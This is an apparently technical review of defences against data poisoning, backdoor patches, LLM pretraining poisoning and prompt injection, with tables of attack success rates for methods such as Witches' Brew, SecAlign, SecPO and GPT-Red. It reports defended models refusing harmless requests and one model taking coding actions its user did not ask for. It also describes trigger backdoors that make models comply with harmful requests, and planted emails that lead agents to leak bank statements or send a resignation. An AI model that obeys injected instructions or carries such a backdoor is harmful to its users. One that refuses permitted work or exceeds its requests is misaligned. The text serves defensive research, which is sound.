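| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Cutout blanks out a random rectangle of an image. MaxUp makes several such copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The choice of copy depends on the current model, much as in the worst-of-ten training against rotations, so MaxUp is closer to robust optimisation than the other augmentations are.

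CutMix and mixup appear about equally effective against an attacker who knows the defence. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that CutMix is better, because their adaptive attack succeeded 60% of the time against CutMix and 72% against mixup. But the basic attack succeeded against CutMix 75% of the time, and an attacker who knows the defence could use that instead. Each figure also comes from only 20 runs, so the gap between 60% and 72% could be due to chance.

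The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff also holds only for the weaker defences. Mixup and CutMix barely reduced accuracy, but the more effective of the two attacks still succeeded against them most of the time. MaxUp cut that attack's success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy by six points, which is still a better tradeoff than differentially private training offered.

### Adversarial training against poisons

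Ordinary adversarial training alters an image so that the model gets that image wrong. A poisoner alters training images so that the model later gets a *different* image wrong. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to this threat by simulating a poisoning attack in every batch:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets. In most of the experiments, three quarters of the images were poisons.
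2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Alter the poisons, within a limit per pixel, so that training on them would push the model towards giving the targets the wrong label.
4. Train on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their correct labels.

The third step can use any known poisoning attack. The researchers mostly used gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew. If x_p and x_t are the poisons and targets, it looks for the change δ that maximises

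$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_p+\delta),\,y_p\big),\ \ \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)\Big)$$

The first gradient is computed on the poisons with their correct labels, and the second on the targets with the wrong label. When the two point in the same direction, a training step on the poisons has much the same effect as a step on mislabelled targets, even though every label in the data is correct. The defender doesn't know the attacker's real target, so the method uses new random targets in each batch.

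A real attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute model, which takes Witches' Brew 250 search steps. The defender can attack the actual model as it trains, so the researchers used only five steps.

With this defence, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, even though the attacker had prepared the poison on a model with the same defence. The success rate of another attack, MetaPoison, fell from 69.5% to 10%. Training against gradient matching also protected models against several other attacks.

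The next table covers the Bullseye Polytope attack when the defender retrains only the last layer of a network. The two filters are spectral signatures, which looks for an unusual direction in the network's features, and activation clustering, which looks for separate groups.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |
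| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% | 7 min |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.78% | 8 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |

The filters were better in every respect, but they were set up with the exact number of poisoned images. This attack also clusters its poisoned images around the target, which makes them easy to find. When the researchers trained whole networks from scratch, simulated poisons protected against gradient matching much better than the filters did.

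Ordinary adversarial training also stopped most of the attacks, but it greatly reduced accuracy. It teaches the model to ignore small pixel changes, and the poison here consists of such changes to correctly labelled images. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier warning about giving more weight to examples with high losses.

Backdoor patches were harder to defend against. Geiping and colleagues added a patch, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo, to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained the model with several kinds of simulated patch.

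| Training | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 80% |
| Random noise patches | 30% | 66% |
| Patches optimised to be the worst | 63% | 80% |
| Patches from other images | 26% | 26% |

Searching for the worst patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and hardly helped, probably because the search is too hard for a gradient method. Pasting in patches from other images, which is CutMix, worked best, but the attack still succeeded a quarter of the time.

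### Later tests on a shared benchmark

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, compared several of these defences on the same sets of poisoned CIFAR-10 images. When they trained networks from scratch with 500 images poisoned by gradient matching, only about 40 of them (8%) were responsible for the attack's success. Dropping the examples with the highest losses removed mostly clean images and left the effective poison in place.

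Early in training, the gradients of the effective poisons became unlike those of any other example. Every few passes through the data, the researchers' defence, EPIC, picks a set of representative examples in each class and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other examples assigned to it.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
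|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 15 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.13% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 31 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.34% | 16 min |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 1% | 90.67% | 122 min |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters | 0% | 87.97% | 146 min |
| EPIC, lightest setting | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 min |

Training with simulated poisons worked well in this independent test but took eight to ten times as long as undefended training. These results are for 40 passes through the data. With the usual 200 passes, the attack's success rate without a defence rose from 25% to 45%, so a defence that works in a short run may not work in a full one. EPIC kept the success rate at about 2% over 200 passes, but the researchers considered simulated poisons too slow to test at that length.

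The attacks' authors prepared the poisoned images in this benchmark without EPIC in mind. An attacker could try to evade EPIC by giving the effective poisons similar gradients, the same clustering idea that defeated the older filters. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that this would take too much computation, but they leave part of the question to future work.

### Partitioning the data and voting

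*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage from poisoned data by letting each example affect only one of many models. The defender divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and returns the models' most common answer. A fixed formula (a hash) assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example doesn't move the others.

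Suppose 50 spam filters, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an email, 34 for "spam" and 16 for "legitimate". An attacker who adds one training email changes only one part of the data, and so at most one vote. Each switched vote reduces the lead of 18 by two, because "spam" loses a vote and "legitimate" gains one. Nine planted emails could at worst produce a tie at 25 votes each, and a tenth could change the result.

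In general, let n_c be the votes for the winning class and n_c′ the votes for a rival. After ρ changes to the data, the winner has at least n_c − ρ votes and the rival at most n_c′ + ρ. The winner is still ahead or level as long as

$$\rho\ \le\ \frac{n_c-n_{c'}}{2}$$

If ties go to the rival, the lead is treated as one vote smaller, so the email in the example is safe against eight planted emails instead of nine. Removing a training example also counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because the original disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

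The only assumption about the models is that training always gives the same result on the same data, which requires fixed random seeds. The argument also works in reverse, so a company that holds possibly poisoned data can count the votes and know that clean data would have given the same answer, correct or not, provided the two datasets differ by no more than ρ examples.

The number of tolerated changes can't exceed half the number of models, but with more models, each one learns from less data. The median guarantee in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certain to keep their correct label.

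| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Voting works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by more than 20 points and protects against only nine images added to a training set of 50,000. The Witches' Brew attack alters 500 images, and each altered image counts as two changes, so the total of 1,000 is far beyond that protection.

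If the attacker can change only labels, the models can share what they learn from the unlabelled images, and the results are far better. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.02% accurate, with a median guarantee against up to 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by assigning each example to several models according to a plan. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, no defence with N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Voting among N/n models already comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, the main way to improve is to find learners that need fewer examples, which is also why sharing unlabelled images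 helped so much.

These guarantees assume that the attacker poisons a fixed dataset once. Companies that keep updating a model with user feedback face an attacker who can watch the model and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues derived limits on the damage such an attacker can do (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, 2025), but so far they can compute these limits only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers.

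### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

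Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

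The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

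The result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a harder case, in which poisoned pretraining data must make an AI agent take a particular action after all the later training.

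If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to be judged by how many poisoned documents it misses. A filter that catches 98.4% would still miss about 250 if an attacker planted 16,000. Voting helps little at this scale, because tolerating 250 added documents takes a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 separate language models.

An attacker also has to get poisoned documents into the training data. Earlier work focused on sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead measures how much text planted on ordinary web pages survives crawling, text extraction and quality filtering.

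The fixed number may not apply to every poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuning poison whose success depended on its share of the data rather than on the number of examples. The poison survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

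## Language models trained against prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request, its developer's instructions and any web page or email it reads as one stream of text. A **prompt injection** is an instruction that an attacker plants in this text to make the model do something its user or developer doesn't want. Some models, called agents, can also act through tools such as an email account. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer the emails that arrived overnight. One email is from an attacker, and its hidden instructions lead the agent to send out the user's bank statements.

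This is test-time manipulation, because the attacker doesn't change the model. An *indirect* injection arrives in material from a third party, like the email in the example. In a *direct* injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override its developer's instructions. OpenAI's two most striking figures for its recent training cover only direct injections.

### Allowed changes without a distance

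An attack budget for images limits how far each colour value can change. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text, because the size of an edit is a poor measure of its effect. Adding "not" reverses an instruction, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. An attacker who owns a web page can also fill it with any text, much as a malware author can rewrite most of a file.

Researchers instead specify where the attacker can write. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the user's request but can only add text to the accompanying data. The software labels this data as untrusted, and the attacker can't remove the label. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files, sometimes with a length limit. The rest of the attacker's budget is mostly the number of attempts allowed,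 so a success rate over 800 attempts per task isn't comparable with one over a single attempt.

Training also requires a correct answer for each attacked input. For indirect injections, this is usually the answer the undefended model gives to the same input without the injection, so the defender can generate the answers automatically.

### Prepared examples

The well-known defences StruQ and SecAlign are forms of data augmentation. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) says that StruQ leaves half of the training examples unchanged and inserts one of two kinds of injection into the rest. The model learns to answer the original request in both cases. SecAlign also gives the model a wrong answer for each example, which obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the right one. Meta-SecAlign applies this method to newer models.

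Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, where it cut the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 98.1% to 1.8%. But an attack program that could revise its injection up to 800 times against the defended model succeeded in 89.1% of cases, so the result on the fixed set was a poor guide to resistance against new attacks.

Prepared examples can also leave out whole kinds of attack. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a larger Meta-SecAlign model resisted every injection that demanded immediate action, but 11.8% of delayed injections took effect in a later turn. *LocalAlign* (2026) keeps the same general approach but generates harder examples, partly to protect against attackers who tailor their goals to the data, for example by trying to change which product a model recommends.

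### Recomputing the attacks during training

Chen and colleagues replaced the prepared injections with new attacks on the current model. For each training example, a separate language model proposes eight injections in each round, the model in training responds to them, and a third model judges how far each response obeys the attacker. The proposals improve over 30 rounds, and the model then trains on the best of the 240 attempts. The 19,157 examples required about 4.6 million attempts in total, and training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

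This is adversarial training in the strict sense, although 240 attempts can cover only a tiny part of the possible text. The researchers also changed the loss. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the new model with the undefended one. Let x be the clean input, x̃ the same input with an injection, y₊ the right response and y₋ the response that obeys the attacker. If π₀ is the undefended model and π_θ the model in training, the DPO loss is

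$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid\tilde x)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_+\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid\tilde x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the new model's preference for the right response rises above the old model's. But the old model is a poor standard on injected inputs, since it tends to obey the attacker. SecPO therefore measures the old model's preference on the clean input, replacing x̃ with x in the second logarithm.

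Suppose the second logarithm is −20 on the injected input and +20 on the clean one, and the new model gives both responses the same probability. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the DPO loss is only 0.13, although the model is as likely to obey the attacker as the user. The SecPO loss is 2.13, and the update is about seven times as large as with DPO.

Chen and colleagues added the two changes one at a time. The table shows the success rates of two attack methods not used in training. One, an evolutionary search, had up to 800 attempts per case. The other, a trained attacker, learned by trial and error against each defended model, then had ten attempts per case.

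| Training | Llama, evolutionary search | Llama, trained attacker | Qwen, evolutionary search | Qwen, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Prepared injections, DPO | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Optimised injections, DPO | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Optimised injections, SecPO | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped on both models. Comparing the second and third rows nearly isolates the effect of better attacks, though the optimised injections took far more computation to produce.

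For Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the researchers reused the injections they had saved while training Llama instead of computing new ones, so this was augmentation with stored attacks. It worked well, unlike the stored attacks in Rivas and Frank's experiment. One likely reason is that an injection can't give away the correct answer, whereas the changes to personal records in that experiment probably did.

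The results don't show how much recomputing the attacks contributed. Llama gained more than Qwen against the evolutionary search and less against the trained attacker, and the two models differ in size and design. A fair test would be to train the same model once on stored injections and once on fresh ones. Much of the benefit may come from stronger and more varied examples, since putting the saved injections into another training recipe, without changing anything else in the data, cut the evolutionary search's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

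The injections that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one set of agent tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so a user might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

### Changes to internal representations

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Unlike text, an embedding can change by a tiny amount, so the defender can limit the size of the change and look for the worst one by following the gradient, instead of searching through words. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods, CAT and CAPO, as much more efficient than generating text attacks during training. The paper adds a form of DRO that gives harder examples more weight. The drawback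 is that the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real text, just as the altered features in feature-space attacks on malware detectors may not correspond to any real program.

Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, reports a better balance between jailbreak resistance and usefulness. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each training example and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection. They tried three positions in the text but did not find the method effective, and returned to searching for text instead of optimising embeddings.

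*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) also trains on internal values, but without attacking them. The method penalises the squared difference between a model's internal values on an injected prompt and the original model's values on the clean prompt, only at the last few tokens before the answer, which the two prompts share. Because the injections are prepared in advance and the method doesn't search for the worst internal change, it is data augmentation with an unusual loss.

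The researchers compared training on internal values with training on the same prompts to reproduce the original model's answers. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on internal values. An attacker trained on each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on answers and 37.0% after training on internal values. Testing only with the fixed attacks would therefore have favoured the defence that was weaker against a trained attacker. Neither method defended another model, Gemma-4-E4B, effectively.

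### Hardening ChatGPT Atlas

Companies can also collect attacks that beat their current model and train the next version on them. The attacks may come from red-teamers (people paid to break the system), other models or real incidents. According to Wallace and colleagues, these collections are so small that models can overfit to the attack patterns in them, which is one reason to automate the search for attacks.

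OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a loop of this kind for Atlas, a web browser whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for successful attempts. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

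In one demonstration, a planted email made OpenAI's Atlas agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had requested. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained the agent against them, prioritising attacks that still worked. It then released the new version to all Atlas users.

This resembles RAD's cycle of attack and retraining, but lacks RAD's stopping rule and its bound on the loss. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company expects prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

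### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger effort, in which an attack model called GPT-Red learned through self-play against a group of defender models that were training at the same time.

1. Choose a task, a defender, a place where the attacker can write and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final version.
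3. Check that the attack follows the rules, and give it no reward if it doesn't.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the task, then update both models.

The defender is rewarded for finishing its task, which makes it harder for it to succeed by refusing everything. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, much like the greedy attack on Android malware detectors. The attacker learned to look for each model's weaknesses when it faced several different defenders.

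GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent models. In a repeat of a public red-teaming contest, it attacked GPT-5.1 successfully in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on a smaller model. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could test its drafts, and one that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defenders on held-out direct injections, and did so in the least time. This supports training the attacker and defender together, but the comparison didn't test the final product.

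OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections to train GPT-5.6. The company calls this adversarial training, but neither published account makes clear whether GPT-Red kept generating new attacks against GPT-5.6 as GPT-5.6 changed. If it didn't, the last stage was augmentation with stored attacks, though from an unusually strong source.

### What the figures for GPT-5.6 leave open

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reports that, on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

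The sixfold reduction doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because successive models also differ in their data, general ability and other safety training, and OpenAI has not reported results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The older model had probably also been trained with earlier versions of GPT-Red, which OpenAI had used since GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The ratio also omits the actual rates, since a fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

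The 0.05% was measured on tasks that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, but with the same attacker that had supplied its training data. EvadeML was likewise used to test the PDF detectors that had been hardened on it. The figure is also an average over single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could be much lower or higher.

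For other, harder tests in the technical paper, Wallace and colleagues held out the more successful half of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, several datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Scoring errors in some of the tests make 100% impossible. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original contest, but those people were attacking older models and couldn't adapt to this one.

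OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how several generations of models scored against known indirect injections. Connectors link a model to services such as email. The last column shows scores against stronger versions of the attacks.

| Model | Connectors, attacks resisted | Search and function calling, attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
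| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Resistance was already rising before GPT-Red was finished, and GPT-5.5 has no score, so it is unclear how much of the last jump came with GPT-5.6. Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, did better on the stronger attacks, so robustness doesn't simply follow general ability. The gain was specific to prompt injection. Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, which fits the technical paper's statement that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks.

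### Tests by outside researchers

Chen and colleagues compared models from several developers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. They attacked the models using an evolutionary search, with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 87.6% |
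| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 90.7% |

The GPT-5.2 success rate comes from an earlier paper that used the same kind of attack, and the models didn't all use the same amount of reasoning. The gap between the last two rows is only two cases out of 80, so it isn't evidence that SecPO is safer than GPT-5.5. But a small open model can evidently reach a similar level of safety on this test through training alone.

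GPT-5.5 did well here even though GPT-Red could reliably break it, so a low success rate for one strong attack doesn't rule out a much higher rate for another. Results can also vary widely between models from the same company. On a different set of AgentDojo cases, the attack success rate was 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had announced further progress, including with GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Chen and colleagues still don't consider the problem solved, partly because some secure models refuse too often.

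### Ordinary tasks and refusals

A model that does nothing is safe from prompt injection, so attack success rates should be reported with a measure of usefulness. In an extreme case, *Heads of Security* (2026) reproduced a published test of SecAlign and found that none of 100 attacks succeeded, but 91 of the outputs were invalid. Only the other nine counted as evidence of resistance.

Training on prepared examples can also teach a model to react to the form of an attack instead of its purpose. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused 90% of the time, and its accuracy on that question fell from 62% to 5%. With SecAlign, it refused 34% of the time. The models had evidently learned to treat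 text near the end of a prompt as suspect. Inserting a single word common in attacks could also raise refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

These were older models, and the damage isn't inevitable. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, neither Meta-SecAlign nor SecPO changed the average score on six ordinary benchmarks by more than a point. Meta-SecAlign puts its training injections at the beginning or the end of the data with equal probability, which may weaken the link between position and attack. However, individual scores can fall even when the average barely changes. Training Llama on optimised injections with the DPO loss lowered its instruction-following score from 24.0% to 19.4%, and the SecPO loss restored it to 23.7%.

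Refusals remain a problem in some commercial models. AgentDyn is a set of 60 agent tasks that require the model to act on what it reads. With no attack, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals. The undefended Qwen model and its SecPO version both completed 71.7%.

OpenAI states that it tested GPT-5.6 for both general ability and excessive refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives figures for refusals. The system card contains some indirect evidence against excessive caution, since Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions in coding work that its user had not asked for.

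## Which baselines are fair

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with an older model couldn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Isolating the effect of one component requires a **matched baseline**, which is the same as the new method except for that component. Both need the same data, architecture, computing budget and rule for ending training, and their settings need to be tuned equally thoroughly. They also need to face equally strong attacks in the final test.

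Adversarial training for images is a good example of what unmatched baselines can hide, because researchers have worked for years on the same task, CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table lists seven entries for that task from the RobustBench leaderboard. All the networks are WideResNets (WRN). WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Entry | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
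|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training, stopped early, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES with better settings, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| Larger network, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Images from a better generator, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
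| More computation, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points across the seven entries, although all of them use either PGD training or TRADES. Anyone who compared a new method from 2023 only with the 2018 entry could have credited it with a gain of more than 26 points, most of which came from other changes.

### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Its robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the network kept improving on the attacked training images. The researchers call this *robust overfitting* and also found it on three other datasets, with L2-limited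 attacks, and when training with FGSM or TRADES.

TRADES seemed much better than PGD training largely because its training stopped early and PGD training didn't. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but its code ended training soon after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. When they stopped PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack.

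Using the test images to pick the best point in training is also unfair, because it rewards lucky fluctuations. Rice and colleagues instead held back 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. A smaller network stopped this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images, so a fair stopping rule lowers robust accuracy very little.

A method that only slows robust overfitting, as training with the BETA attack did, will look better than PGD training if the two are compared after the final epoch.

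### Tuning

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used between 30 and 300 passes through the data and three different strengths of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Few researchers had treated weight decay as important, but raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in PGD training increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who tuned on clean images would have missed the effect.

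Their results also allow a fair comparison of PGD training with TRADES. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the same network, WRN-34-10.

| Training | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads PGD training by 2.2 or 1.6 points in robust accuracy, depending on the value, and its clean accuracy is lower by about the same amount. Comparing well-tuned TRADES with poorly tuned PGD training would increase the lead to 5.1 points. Comparing poorly tuned TRADES with well-tuned PGD training would put PGD training ahead by more than a point.

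Rice and colleagues' comparison had the second mismatch. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD training, while the TRADES code they compared it with used 0.0002. PGD training came out 1.1 points ahead, close to the 1.25 points in the table for the same pairing. Their main finding about early stopping still holds, but the comparison probably made PGD training look slightly too good.

Other settings also affect robust accuracy. Switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, to Adam lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by about 4.5 points. Label smoothing, which trains the model to predict with slightly less than full confidence, raised robust accuracy by up to about a point. Many published improvements are no larger than this, so they could easily come from an unreported setting.

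### Averaged weights and augmentation

Data augmentation is an example of a component whose value depends on what else is in the recipe. Rice and colleagues tried mixup and cutout alongside adversarial training and found no clear gain over early stopping. Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, then showed that augmentation does help when the defender also averages the model's weights over time:

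$$\theta'\ \leftarrow\ \tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

After each update, the average θ′ moves slightly towards the current weights θ. With τ = 0.999, it reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates. The defender trains θ as usual but deploys θ′.

Without averaging, the best robust accuracy with CutMix was about the same as with ordinary random crops. With averaging, CutMix beat ordinary crops by 3.06 points and mixup beat them by 0.91. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that the average acts like a vote among many versions of the model, which works best when the versions are equally accurate but make different errors. With ordinary crops, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, which also makes the average worse. CutMix prevents most of that decline. Together, CutMix and averaging raised the best result without outside data from 57.20% to 60.07%.

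Adding one component at a time to plain adversarial training would have made CutMix look useless. When two components may interact, a fair test needs all four combinations: neither, each alone, and both.

### Generated images

The largest jump on the leaderboard came with generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained only on that dataset's training images, and RobustBench doesn't count its output as extra data. Even so, a method with 50 million generated images has a large advantage over one with only the original 50,000.

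The leaderboard has several entries for the same network, WRN-28-10. Its robust accuracy was 60.73% with one million images from an older generator, 63.38% with 100 million older images, and 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity, although the entries also differ in other settings.

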